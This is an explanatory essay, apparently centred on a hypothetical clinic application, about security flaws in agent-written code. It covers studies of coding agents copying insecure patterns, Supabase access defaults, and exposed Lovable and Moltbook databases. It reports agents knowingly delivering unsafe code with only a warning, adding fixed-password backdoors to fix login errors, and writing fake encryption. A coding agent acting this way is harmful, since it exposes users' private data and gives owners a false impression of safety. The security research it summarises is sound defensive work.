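| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The individual losses are small. Opus 5's 2.1-point loss is six applications out of 288, which chance could easily produce. The 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours is more convincing, because it rests on more runs and appears in all three models. It also isolates the effect of security better, since both sets of neighbours are equally good examples of working code.

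Two further checks suggest that the agents were copying specific patterns, not just getting distracted by bad code. The scores changed little and in no consistent direction when the neighbours' weaknesses were of types that didn't apply to the new application. When the researchers gave the neighbours only one type of weakness, the new applications had more weaknesses of that type. The increases were largest for badly protected passwords and other credentials, access to files outside the permitted folder, and cross-site scripting.

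### The same function with and without a check

The second experiment uses real projects written in C and C++, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart-card software OpenSC. These languages let a program write past the end of the memory reserved for a piece of data, which can crash the program or give an attacker control of it. Sun and colleagues removed the code around 20 known flaws of this general kind and asked agents to write the missing part.

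Each task has two versions with the same request and the same gap to fill. Similar code elsewhere in the project contains the necessary safety check in only one version. A result counts as correct and secure if the project builds and an input known to trigger the original flaw no longer triggers it.

One OpenSC task shows what happens. The agent has to add a two-byte file number to the end of a path, and the space for the path is limited. A function for another type of card already does this. In simplified form, the secure version is:

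```c
if (path->length >= MAX_LENGTH - 2) return ERROR;
path->bytes[path->length++] = file_id / 256;
path->bytes[path->length++] = file_id % 256;
```

The insecure version lacks the first line. In one published run with that version, GPT-5.6 Sol found the function, wrote that it matched the request and copied its logic, and the test input crashed the program. In a run with the secure version, Sol wrote that it was applying the block "verbatim", and the program did not crash. Sol did much the same thing both times, so the safe result is no evidence that it took the path's length into account.

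Over five attempts at each of the 20 tasks, Sol produced correct and secure results 91% of the time when the surrounding code was secure and 42% of the time when it was insecure. This difference of 49 percentage points was the largest among the five models tested. The smallest was 25 points, and the average was 35.4. Sun and colleagues write these differences with a percent sign, but they are percentage points, as are the 3.4 and 7.8 from the first experiment.

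### Why the second effect is so much larger

The figures 3.4 and 35.4 differ partly because they use different baselines. The first compares insecure neighbours with no neighbours, while the second compares insecure code with secure code. With secure neighbours as the baseline, the first experiment's figure is 7.8, which is still far below 35.4.

Sun and colleagues attribute it to how much the agent needs the existing code. To complete a function in OpenSC, an agent has to find out how OpenSC represents a path, whereas it can write a new backend without opening the neighboring folders.

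The selection of tasks probably adds to the effect. The researchers kept a C or C++ task only if another part of the project performed a similar operation, whereas a neighbouring backend only had to share a type of weakness. An automatic comparison found sufficiently similar code elsewhere for 253 of the 804 known flaws that passed the first filter. The 35.4 points therefore measure how strongly agents follow a close example when there is one, not how much damage existing flaws do in an average project.

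The two scores also differ in how much the surrounding code can change them. A backend has to pass all its tests and withstand all the exploits, so many runs may fail regardless of the surrounding code. But in the C and C++ tasks, one missing check can decide the result.

A prescriptions page in the clinic's application seems closer to the second experiment, because it has to use the same login and patient records as the appointments page and performs almost the same operation. But forgetting a length check in C is a different mistake from forgetting an ownership check in Rails, so the effect may not be the same size.

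### Asking for consistency or for care

Sun and colleagues repeated both experiments with an extra sentence or two in the request. In one version, they told the agent to explore the existing code and follow its structure and style. In another, they told it to be careful with existing code and not bring in bugs from it. In the third, they added the general security reminder that had helped agents working without neighbouring code.

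In the C and C++ projects, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings changed as follows:

| Addition to the request | Gap across the five models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 |
| Follow the existing style | 39 to 55 |
| Take care, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 |

The request to follow the existing style mentions only structure and style, and a person would probably not read it as permission to leave out a safety check. But it lowered every model's score when the surrounding code was insecure. In the backend experiment, it doubled GLM 5.3's loss from insecure surrounding code, from 4.5 points to 9. It also increased the models' gains when the surrounding code was secure.

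With insecure neighbours, the request to take care brought Opus 5 back to the level it reached without neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 a little and made no difference to Sol, compared with no extra instruction. For all three models, secure neighbours helped less under this request than under the instruction to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on the neighbours altogether. If they had been sorting good patterns from bad ones, they should have kept the benefit of secure neighbours while avoiding the harm of insecure ones.

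The security reminder helped more in absolute terms. In the C and C++ tasks, it raised Sol's score from 91% to 100% when the nearby code was secure and from 42% to 68% when it was insecure. That is a large improvement from one sentence, but Sol still failed 32 of its 100 runs with insecure code nearby.

The condition with no extra instruction may not have been neutral. The tests ran in Claude Code and Codex with their default settings, and both OpenAI's published prompt and the extracted Claude Code instructions include a direction to follow existing conventions. If the tested versions had similar instructions, agents given the ordinary user's request were already somewhat encouraged to copy existing code.

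### A flaw the agents could find afterwards

An agent might repeat a flaw because it doesn't recognise it. To test this, Sun and colleagues returned to the sessions in which three models had written vulnerable code in the insecure C and C++ projects. They continued each session twice, once asking the agent to review its code and report whether it contained any bugs, and once asking it to explain why it had written the code that way. Neither continuation included the other question or its answer.

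The last column comes from a larger set of runs. In those runs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each checked the agents' closing messages, including Opus 5.5's own, for any warning about the flaw.

| Model | Identified the flaw when asked to review | Cited similarly flawed code when asked to explain | Warned about the flaw without being asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
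| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |
| Average | 69.9% | 76.5% | 3.9% |

The two main results imply that each model both identified the flaw and cited the flawed example in at least 39% to 55% of its cases, depending on the model. So a lack of security knowledge can't explain most of the failures.

Sun and colleagues conclude that agents can put consistency with the repository ahead of security. That describes the result well, but two processes could produce it. The agent may have noticed the missing check and copied the code anyway. Or it may have followed the existing code without looking for a problem until somebody asked. Only the first would mean that the agent knowingly put consistency ahead of security. The second seems at least as likely, because the review question prompts a search for bugs and the original request didn't.

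A review step before the agent finishes might be enough if it never looked for the flaw, but an agent that saw the flaw and carried on would also need to give security more weight, perhaps through training.

The 76.5% doesn't measure how often copying caused the flaw, because it relies on the models' explanations of their code. A model writes its explanation as new text, with the whole session in its context, including the point where it opened the similar file. Someone else reading the same record could give the same explanation without knowing what caused the choice. The evidence that copying caused the flaw is the comparison between secure and insecure surrounding code, since that comparison doesn't depend on the models' explanations.

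The review figure is also limited because the researchers asked only about vulnerable code. Anthropic warns in its advice for Claude Code that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work. The researchers counted only answers that identified the specific flaw, which ruled out vague warnings, but a long list of suspicions might still have included the right one. Asking about the sound versions as well would show how many false alarms the clinic's manager would have to deal with.

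Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a good repair either. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns that Separate Human* (2026) describes a test in which models had to correct insecure code. They did best where a standard library function fixed the problem and worst where they had to add a check the original lacked. Repairing the clinic's code would mean adding such a check, because it never verifies ownership.

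### The clinic's second controller

The first appointments controller can influence the prescriptions page in either direction:

```ruby
# A sound first controller and its likely copy
@appointment  = current_user.appointments.find(params[:id])
@prescription = current_user.prescriptions.find(params[:id])

# A flawed first controller and its likely copy
@appointment  = Appointment.find(params[:id])
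@prescription = Prescription.find(params[:id])
```

With the first pair, the agent limits prescriptions to the logged-in patient even if the manager never mentions privacy. With the second pair, any patient can read somebody else's prescription by changing the number in the address. The agent might then add invoices and test results in the same way.

Early mistakes may become harder to undo as the application grows. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the existing style, increasing the number of neighbours from one to five increased both the benefit of secure neighbours and the harm from insecure ones. They suggest that each accepted flaw can become a template for later ones. Correcting the appointments controller wouldn't correct code already copied from it. Their experiments cover only a single step, so nobody has yet measured how quickly flaws spread this way over months of work.

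The evidence for this flaw is also less direct. The backend experiment included access control weaknesses, but they were not among the three weaknesses that spread most.

Rails defaults can limit how much unsafe code there is for an agent to copy. Rails escapes text in pages automatically, so an agent that follows the clinic's existing templates will normally produce safe pages too. Rails has no such default for the ownership check, and leaving it out raises no error in the fourth controller, just as it raised none in the first.

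### Whether one careful review is enough

It seems the clinic could solve all this cheaply by paying a programmer to review the first controller closely. Agents would then repeat a sound pattern. The controller is short, and the experiments suggest the review would also benefit pages requested later.

An automated reviewer could further reduce the effort. OpenAI reports that its reviewer catches a large share of known serious problems using a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. As its reasoning time decreases, its performance drops faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test includes only problems people had already found, so it can't measure how well the reviewer finds flaws people missed.

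The review is worth doing, but it can approve a pattern that is unsafe elsewhere. Suppose the clinic first builds a public list of its doctors. A careful reviewer would approve `Doctor.find(params[:id])` there, because anyone may read a doctor's profile. If an agent then copies the lookup for appointments, people can read appointments that aren't theirs.

The agent may also copy from something the reviewer never saw. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied editors that suggest a programmer's next change based on recently viewed files and recent edits. In scenarios designed to expose the risk, an open model called Zeta carried insecure file handling from test code into the real application every time. It also brought back passwords and keys that the programmer had typed and then undone. These results come from a suggestion model in deliberately difficult situations, so they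 don't predict how often an agent would do the same.

Commented-out code can have a similar effect. *Comment Traps* (2025), one of the few studies to test this, reports that flawed commented-out code led GitHub Copilot and Cursor to produce more defects, and that telling the tools to ignore it reduced the defects by at most 21.84%. A reviewer could reasonably skip such code because it never runs.

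The clinic also can't assume that people will keep reviewing carefully after the first controller. In a survey by Lyu and colleagues about editor suggestions, 81.1% of developers had noticed security problems, but only 12.3% explicitly checked the security of the code they accepted. Most respondents programmed for a living, unlike the clinic's manager.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team's product of about a million lines of code, all written by Codex. The agent repeated patterns from the repository, including poor ones, and the team spent every Friday cleaning up. This became unmanageable as the codebase grew, so the team wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents check the code for departures from them every day.

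The clinic's application would be far smaller, and a programmer might need only an hour for its first controller. But someone would have to check again whenever a new page served different people or held more private data than the page the agent copied.

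## Database defaults that agents bypass

The clinic would need less of this checking if the rule about who may read patient records were attached to the database table. An agent then couldn't lose the rule by copying the wrong lookup into a new controller. Row-level security works this way in Supabase, which hosts the databases of many vibe-coded applications.

Supabase also had a safe default. It turned on row-level security for tables created in its dashboard but left it off for tables created with SQL. A table's exposure therefore depended on how it was created, and coding agents normally use SQL.

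### A database the browser can reach

Many Supabase applications have no controller between the browser and the database. Supabase generates a web interface to the database, called the Data API, and code in the visitor's browser sends requests directly to it. The interface follows a naming convention much like those in Rails, so a table called `patients` gets the address `/rest/v1/patients` without any configuration.

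Each request includes a key that identifies the clinic's project. Any visitor can copy the key out of the page. Supabase designed it to be public, so it can't be what keeps patient records private. As Supabase's *Securing your API* explains, that job falls to the access controls in Postgres, the underlying database system:

- A grant lets a role use a table at all. Visitors who haven't logged in have the role `anon`, and everyone who has logged in shares the role `authenticated`.
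- Row-level security, if it is on, hides every row that no policy allows.
- A policy is the condition a row has to meet, such as belonging to the user who is asking.

For a stranger who requests the whole `patients` table, the combinations work out like this:

| Grant to `anon` | Row-level security | Policy for `anon` | What the stranger gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | On or off | Any | An error |
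| Yes | On | None | An empty list |
| Yes | On | Always true | Every patient |
| Yes | Off | Any | Every patient |

The default in the last row is easy to miss because Postgres accepts a policy for a table that has row-level security turned off, but doesn't enforce it. An agent could write a correct policy but omit the line that turns row-level security on, leaving the policy with no effect.

### One table, two creation paths

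Suppose that in 2025 the clinic's agent added a table of patients with this migration:

```sql
create table public.patients (
  id bigint generated always as identity primary key,
  user_id uuid references auth.users,
  name text,
  phone text,
  allergies text
);
```

Supabase's default settings gave both roles full use of the new table, as if the agent had also written:

```sql
grant select, insert, update, delete
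  on public.patients to anon, authenticated;
```

Row-level security stayed off, so anyone with the public key could send the request below and receive every patient's name, phone number and allergies. The same grant also let them change or delete those records.

```
GET /rest/v1/patients?select=*
```

If the manager had created the table in the dashboard, Supabase would have turned on row-level security, and the request would have returned an empty list.

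The two defaults behind the SQL table each make sense separately. Postgres leaves row-level security off, which does little harm in an ordinary Postgres database because only the owner can use a new table. Supabase gave the public roles access to new tables, which did little harm as long as row-level security was on. The agent's table combined the two defaults, so the public roles had access to it and row-level security was off.

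The default treated people and agents alike, since a person who typed the same SQL got the same open table. But Supabase (2026), explaining the old design in an April announcement, says a human used to review each change to the database's structure and turn on row-level security along the way. The dashboard protected people who didn't know about the setting, and those who wrote SQL instead were more likely to know about it. An agent working for the clinic's manager writes SQL for a user who has never heard of row-level security.

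The old default could also affect a Rails application. If the clinic had used Supabase only to host its Rails database, a Rails migration would normally have created `patients` with the same open grants, and the Data API would have served the table even though the application never used the API. An attacker would still have needed the project's key, which such an application has no reason to send to browsers. Supabase recommends turning off the Data API in projects that don't use it.

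Supabase did offer a remedy for the other creation paths. During 2025 it added event triggers to its platform, according to its January review of its security work (Supabase, 2026). An event trigger is code that Postgres runs whenever somebody changes the structure of the database. It can turn on row-level security for each new table, including those created by a migration, a command-line tool or an agent. The dashboard offered this as a one-click setup, and Supabase also emailed project owners about unprotected tables. But owners had to turn the trigger on themselves, and those who most needed it were probably the least likely to know that it existed.

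### One in ten showcase applications

On March 20, 2025, Matt Palmer looked at the network requests of Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. By editing one request, Palmer obtained the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes the wider test that followed, which used a script:

1. The script opened the homepage of each project on Launched, Lovable's public showcase. There were 1,645.
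2. It recorded every request that the page sent to an outside service.
3. It sent the request again, altered to ask for all the data at that address.

The scan found 303 inadequately protected endpoints across 170 projects, or 10.3% of the projects tested. Palmer's report to Lovable listed names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services among the exposed data.

The true share could be higher or lower. The script visited only homepages and never logged in, so it would have missed a table that an application used on an inner page. On the other hand, some tables are supposed to be public, and Palmer doesn't explain how the script distinguished a product catalogue from a leaked customer list. People who write Supabase applications by hand make this mistake too, and nobody ran the script on a similar set of their sites, so the 10.3% can't show that agents do worse.

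It's also unclear how many of the 170 projects were exposed because of how their tables were created. The technical disclosure, *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), points to the difference between tables created in the dashboard and tables created with SQL. But the report to Lovable mentions both projects without row-level security and projects that had set it up incorrectly, and gives no number for either. Three of the six exposed addresses that Palmer published as examples are functions rather than tables, including `get_gemini_api_key`. Row-level security doesn't apply to functions, so turning it on everywhere would not by itself have secured them.

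Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, which might affect the tone of the account. But an engineer at the software company Palantir independently posted about the same weakness on April 14, after extracting home addresses and personal debts from Lovable sites.

### The dispute over responsibility

Palmer published the findings on May 29, 2025. According to the timeline, Lovable had provided no meaningful fix or warning to users by then. A record of the flaw was added the next day to CVE, a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reproduces the official record, which rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and attributes the flaw to an insufficient row-level security policy in Lovable.

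The record also has a "disputed" tag. Lovable objected that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. A copy of the record in CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), last updated on May 30, doesn't contain this objection, so it must have been added later, by August 21.

Xavier Noria had given Homakov much the same answer in 2012, when Rails left mass assignment open. Lovable's answer is partly right, since the company can't know whether a clinic's receptionists should see allergies. But the customer had far less to do with the mistake than GitHub's programmers, who wrote the vulnerable controller themselves. Lovable's agent created both the table and the page that used it. Palmer suspected that many customers didn't understand row-level security or know that their data was exposed.

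Customers can be responsible for writing access policies while the platform is responsible for the defaults that apply until they do. Supabase seems to have settled on roughly this division. In its January review, it still holds each customer responsible for application security, but by then it had spent a year making its defaults stricter.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and chat, spread quickly in early 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, had said he "didn't write one line of code" for it, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

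The security company Wiz found Moltbook's Supabase key in the code the site sent to browsers. The key was supposed to be there, and in Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*, Gal Nagli of Wiz compares it to a project identifier that is harmless as long as row-level security is set up properly. Moltbook had no row-level security, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the key gave read and write access to all of the platform's data, including 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents.

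Fortune (2026) emphasised that anyone on the internet had this access without logging in. A stranger with the tokens could presumably have posted as any agent on the site. Some users had shared keys to other services, such as OpenAI's, in private messages, so the damage could have extended beyond Moltbook. Wiz told Schlicht, who secured the database.

Neowin puts the total at about 4.75 million records and notes that the same request would have returned an error or an empty list if row-level security had been on. The reports don't establish how Moltbook's tables were created, but if Schlicht wrote no code, an agent probably created them.

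By then Supabase had the event trigger, warning labels in the dashboard and email alerts about unprotected tables, but Moltbook's database was open anyway. This case shows that a popular site could launch without anyone acting on the warnings, but one case can't establish how often warnings fail.

### The new default

On April 28, 2026, Supabase announced that new tables in `public`, the part of the database that the Data API normally serves, would no longer get grants automatically. Owners could choose this setting for new projects immediately. The change would become the default for new projects on May 30 and apply to existing projects on October 30.

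Under the new default, the clinic's original migration creates a table that the browser can't reach. To let patients read their own records, the agent has to add:

```sql
grant select on public.patients to authenticated;

alter table public.patients enable row level security;

create policy "Patients read their own record"
  on public.patients for select
  to authenticated
  using ((select auth.uid()) = user_id);
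```

`auth.uid()` returns the logged-in user's ID, so the policy limits each user to their own appointments, as `current_user.appointments` does in the Rails controller. Users who aren't logged in get an error because the `anon` role has no privileges.

The stated reason for the change is that agents, scripts and AI platforms now create tables too, often without a human reading what they did. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that agents create about 60% of the new databases on Supabase's platform. Harold Giménez, who runs product and technology at Supabase, wants agents to finish their work without human intervention, but acknowledges that the company must then find a way to secure work that nobody is looking at.

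The new default suits that situation better, because Postgres enforces it however a table is created. It also helps reviewers, who can now search the migrations for every line that grants access to `anon` to find the tables that strangers can reach. Previously, an unprotected table left no trace in the migration.

Supabase could instead have turned row-level security on for every new table. That would also have kept strangers out, but a legitimate page would have shown an empty list, which looks the same as a clinic with no patients. A missing grant causes an error, so the developer knows what is wrong.

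The change doesn't affect existing tables' grants, so it wouldn't have closed Moltbook's database or any of the tables Palmer found. New functions also remain callable by every role, because Postgres allows that by default and the setting that blocks automatic table grants doesn't change it. A new `get_gemini_api_key` function would be as exposed as the one in Palmer's list unless somebody removed that permission separately.

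Supabase had already made exposed tables harder to find. From March 2026 for new projects and April for existing ones, a stranger with the public key could no longer download a list of all the tables. Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026) called this the first in a series of stricter defaults. Supabase also restricted GraphQL, a query language that Wiz had used to map Moltbook's database. These steps slow an attacker, but Palmer never needed a list, because each page's requests contained the addresses of the useful tables.

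### After the October deadline

The May step went ahead. On June 10 Supabase changed its command-line tool so that local databases would match the "new cloud default", as the commit message reproduced by Coveralls (2026) calls it.

It's less clear what happened in October. Early that month, Supabase's changelog still gave October 30 as the date. Ten days before the deadline, Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026) warned that old scripts that create tables without a grant would start to fail. It described these failures as better than silent exposure, but the notice as short for teams with many scripts.

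After the deadline, Supabase's security guide still described automatic grants as the normal behaviour of existing projects and the new default as a change in progress. Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes*, a feed of the company's announcements, has no entry from October 30 to November 13 confirming the change or announcing a delay. The guide may be out of date, or Supabase may be applying the change gradually, as it did in May. The feed also has no reports of broken applications, but that would be true whether the change had gone smoothly or hadn't started.

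Owners can run the guide's query to list the permissions that new tables receive in their own projects. An empty result means that the Data API roles receive none. The clinic's manager shouldn't assume that a database from 2025 has the new default just because the date has passed.

### An error message that contains the repair

When a request fails because of a missing grant, the error includes a hint with the exact command that would fix it. For the clinic, it might be:

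```sql
GRANT SELECT ON public.patients TO anon;
```

Supabase presents this as a help to agents, which can "self-correct" instead of producing a broken page. The correction could also undo the protection:

1. The agent creates `patients` without a grant and builds a page that lists appointments by patient name.
2. It opens the page without logging in. The request fails, and the harness adds the error and its hint to the model's prompt.
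3. The agent runs the suggested command.
4. The page works. Row-level security is still off, so anyone with the public key can read the whole table.

If the agent had logged in first, the hint would have suggested a grant to `authenticated`. Without row-level security, that grant would let each patient read everybody else's record.

According to the announcement, developers should treat the grant, row-level security and the policies as a unit, but the hint contains only the grant. A model exposed to Supabase's documentation may well add the rest, and Supabase offers instructions for agents that include the grant. But when a model is working to clear an error, little prompts it to go further once the error is gone.

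Nobody appears to have published a count of how often agents stop after the grant. Other results are mixed. Sun and colleagues found that agents often know how to write a protection they left out, but Ong and Vikati found that agents regularly omit protections the request doesn't mention. It would take little effort to ask several agents for the same patient page in fresh projects, with and without the hint, and then request the table as an unauthorized user.

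Even if every agent stopped after the grant, the clinic would be somewhat better off than in 2025. The suggested command lets strangers read patient records but, unlike the old default, doesn't let them change or delete those records. The grant would also be an explicit exception, as long as the agent saved the command in a migration instead of only running it against the live database.

The rollback that Supabase published in the same announcement could reopen much more access. Its first part restores the automatic grants for future tables. Its second part grants both public roles full use of every existing table in the `public` schema, so the owner then has to close the private ones again one at a time. Supabase reasonably offers the rollback for applications that break after opting in early, but a frustrated developer, or an agent acting for one, could also use it just to make the errors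 stop.

Supabase's command-line tool has a similar weakness. Since version 3, released in November 2026, it prompts for confirmation before it changes a hosted project, and the default answer is no. When nobody is there to answer, the command fails unless it includes `--yes`, which an agent can add as easily as a person can.

The automatic row-level security trigger would close most of the gap. If the clinic had it, the agent could run the suggested grant and the table would still return an empty list, because no policy would exist yet. Supabase has both parts, but its guide still tells users to turn on row-level security themselves for tables they create outside the dashboard. Making the trigger standard for new projects seems like the obvious next step. Agents would then encounter more empty lists, and the usual fix is to write a policy.

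### Policies that let everyone in

The shortest policy that fills the list is this one:

```sql
create policy "Allow access"
  on public.patients for select
  using (true);
```

The condition is true for every row, and since the policy doesn't name a role, it also applies to users who haven't logged in. The table would still pass a check that tests only whether it has row-level security and a policy. According to Palmer, the security scanner Lovable introduced in April 2025 ran only that kind of check.

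An always-true policy would be right for the clinic's list of doctors, which is another reason an agent might copy it to `patients`.

A policy like this can also keep exposing data after an attempted fix. Postgres normally shows a row if any of the table's policies allows it. If someone reported the leak and the agent added the strict policy that limits patients to their own record but didn't delete this one, strangers could still read everything. A reviewer who saw only the new migration would see a correct policy and could miss the leak.

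Some evidence suggests that overly permissive policies reach real applications. Palmer returned to Linkable on May 24, 2025, two months after the first report, and found that row-level security now seemed to work for logged-in users. But when Palmer removed the login information from a request, all the restrictions disappeared, and Palmer could read the table and add a record marked as paid without paying. If row-level security was on, Postgres would have blocked those requests unless a policy allowed them, so the site probably had a policy that let users who weren't logged in do anything. This is an inference, because Palmer doesn't publish the policy. According to Palmer, a Lovable employee maintained the site, so inexperience is a less likely explanation.

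Even a carefully written policy may be too coarse. Row-level security shows or hides whole rows, so a policy that lets receptionists see a patient's phone number also lets them see the allergies stored in the same row. Postgres can restrict individual columns, but it does so by role, and Supabase gives receptionists and patients the same `authenticated` role once they log in. The simplest solution is probably to put the allergies in a separate table with a stricter policy. That is harder if an agent has already put every fact about a patient in one table.

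In April 2026 Supabase introduced a preview of RLS Tester, which runs a query as a chosen role and shows which policies apply. This is a better test than checking whether a policy exists, but the tool runs only read queries. It could have revealed that strangers could read Linkable's table, but not that they could add a paid record to it.

Palmer advises owners to send requests directly to the database, first without a login and then as one user asking for another's data. Using the finished site isn't enough, because a page that requests only the logged-in patient's record will display the right one even if the policy allows every record.

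## How a working application conceals an unsafe choice

A page that displays the right record gives the clinic's manager no reason to suspect the access policy behind it. An unsafe choice is hidden when four things are true:

1. The application works for its owner.
2. No test fails.
3. No line of code records the choice.
4. The person responsible doesn't know there was a choice to make.

The last condition concerns the software's owner, so the same code can involve a hidden choice for one owner and not for another. A programmer might write `Appointment.find(params[:id])` for a prototype with made-up patients, knowing that it lets anyone read any record. That programmer has accepted the risk, but the clinic's manager, whose agent wrote the same line, has not.

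| What happens at the clinic | What kind of problem it is |
|---|---|
| The form books two patients into one slot | A plain bug, which the receptionist notices when both turn up |
| The manager runs a week's trial without a login, after reading a warning that strangers could see the data | A risk knowingly accepted |
| The agent writes a database policy that admits everyone | An explicit exception, which a search would find even if the manager never runs one |
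| Any patient can open another patient's appointment | A hidden choice |

The fact that software works is only weak evidence that it is safe. *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (Mawson, 2026) cites a test of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, in which 57% of the agent's solutions worked as intended but only 11.8% were secure.

### Two hundred live applications

Tests like that one use tasks that researchers set. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) instead examined applications that people had already put on the internet. They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, such as a settings folder the tool leaves behind, and found 74,800 projects. After removing tutorials and very small or very large projects, they kept those in which AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of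 both the commits and the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications, including 984 live web applications, from which they picked 200 at random.

They looked for flaws in four steps:

1. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. The audits produced 11,150 reports, many of them about the same flaws.
2. The researchers merged the duplicates and removed any flaw that AI hadn't introduced, which left 2,125.
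3. Another agent checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless probe on the live site. This left 1,287.
4. Two of the researchers examined each remaining flaw separately and kept it only if both judged it exploitable. They ended up with 1,186.

To see what this process might miss, two outside specialists audited 20 of the applications without seeing its results and found nothing new. The process also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice application.

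Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one flaw, and half of those had six or more. Deng and colleagues rated 65.77% of the flaws as critical or high in severity. The 91.0% may overstate the danger, because a single minor flaw, such as a failure to log security events, is enough to count. More worryingly, 64% of the applications had broken access control, the most common type of flaw. About three quarters of those flaws were in server-side code, which an owner who only uses the finished pages never sees. One healthcare provider's application exposed a large amount of customer information.

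The study has no human-written comparison group. OWASP, which publishes a standard list of web application weaknesses, reports broken access control in 3.74% of applications. Deng and colleagues found it in 64%, but they warn against comparing the two rates directly because the applications and detection methods differ so much. Four AI audits followed by a probe of the live site would probably find many flaws in human-written code too.

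So the 91.0% is a good reason for the clinic's manager to expect flaws, but it doesn't show that a human programmer would have left fewer. Testing that would require putting human-written applications of similar size, age and purpose through the same audit. The figure also can't show whether stronger framework defaults would have helped, since most of the applications used similar JavaScript tools. And the sample is limited to people who publish their source code, which many customers of app-building platforms don't do.

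### How the flaws got in

Deng and colleagues then read the code, history and comments around each flaw to work out how it arose. They found eight failure modes and grouped them into memory defects, where the agent forgot a protection; objective defects, where it put a working feature ahead of the protection; and knowledge defects, where it followed a process in which nobody recognised that the protection was needed.

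| Class | Failure mode | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Incomplete change propagation | 110 | The agent adds a key check for new routes but leaves 11 older ones open |
| Forgotten | Forgotten obligations | 50 | A login route never checks the password, and a comment promises to add the check later |
| Outranked by function | Demo-oriented design | 174 | A function named `encrypt` only rewrites login tokens in a form that anyone can reverse |
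| Outranked by function | Function-fix side effects | 100 | After a login error, the agent adds a second way in with a fixed password |
| Never recognised | Hidden security rules | 658 | A page displays outside text without escaping it |
| Never recognised | User-dependent security | 72 | The agent saves database backups in the project, and the user publishes them on GitHub |
| Never recognised | Hallucination | 13 | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist and carries on when the call fails |
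| Never recognised | Insecure instructions | 9 | A project file tells the agent to protect a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher |

Some of these choices are marked by comments in the code. The login route that skips the password contains the comment "For now, just log them in", and a reviewer could find others like it by searching for `TODO`, the usual marker for unfinished work. The search is worthwhile because Deng and colleagues rated 90% of the forgotten obligations as critical or high. Code written for a demonstration sometimes has a comment too.

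Hidden security rules, incomplete changes and steps left to the user are more likely to leave no trace. Together they account for 840 flaws, or 71% of the total. This is only a rough estimate of how many choices were hidden, because some of the 658 flaws in the largest group involve a recognisably dangerous line of code that an automatic scanner could flag, and nobody asked the owners what they knew.

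A reviewer who searches the code for encryption will find the invented encryption function, along with error handling that looks responsible, but the application stores its secrets unprotected. Most invented functions break something visible and get fixed during development, so the 13 in the study are the ones that happened to cause no visible failure.

Framework defaults could probably have prevented many flaws in the largest group, such as unhashed passwords and unchecked input, but not the missing access checks. The hidden rules show up most often as broken access control and injection (a category that includes SQL injection and cross-site scripting).

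### Asking for production code

Deng and colleagues also tested whether better prompts and tools would have prevented the flaws. For 70 of the flaws, they restored the project to its state before the flaw, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked whether the same flaw or a similar one came back.

The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra with a short request in a non-expert's words. Each of seven other set-ups changed one thing, and every set-up had 210 runs:

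| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Say that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Give the agent a set of security-hardening instructions | 11.9% |
| Ask for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Use a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Use a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
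| Write a detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Gaps of two or three points could easily be chance. Deng and colleagues picked tasks in which an agent had already gone wrong once, and they counted only the flaw they were looking for, so the 25.7% isn't an estimate of how often agents write unsafe code.

Asking for production code produced the largest improvement, although the request doesn't mention security. For flaws caused by hidden security rules, it cut bad runs from 16 out of 66 to 4. The model evidently could write most of these protections but often left them out when the request sounded like a quick job. The clinic's manager can ask for production code without knowing what a security header is, but the flaw still appeared in 23 of the 210 runs, and the manager wouldn't know which ones.

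The detailed prompt nearly doubled the baseline rate. Based on the run records, Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the technical instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that models wrote more vulnerable browser extensions when given a closer description of old ones. A manager who pastes in a technical specification without understanding it might get a less secure site than one who writes a plain sentence.

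Asking the agent to review its changes did surprisingly little, given that the agents Sun and colleagues studied found most of the flaws they had copied when asked. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues asked their agents to look for bugs in a separate step after the work was done. Here the request was part of the original task, so the agent may have checked mainly that the feature worked.

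The flaw came back in 434 runs across all eight set-ups. In 90 of them (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk and delivered the unsafe code anyway, often with a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix.

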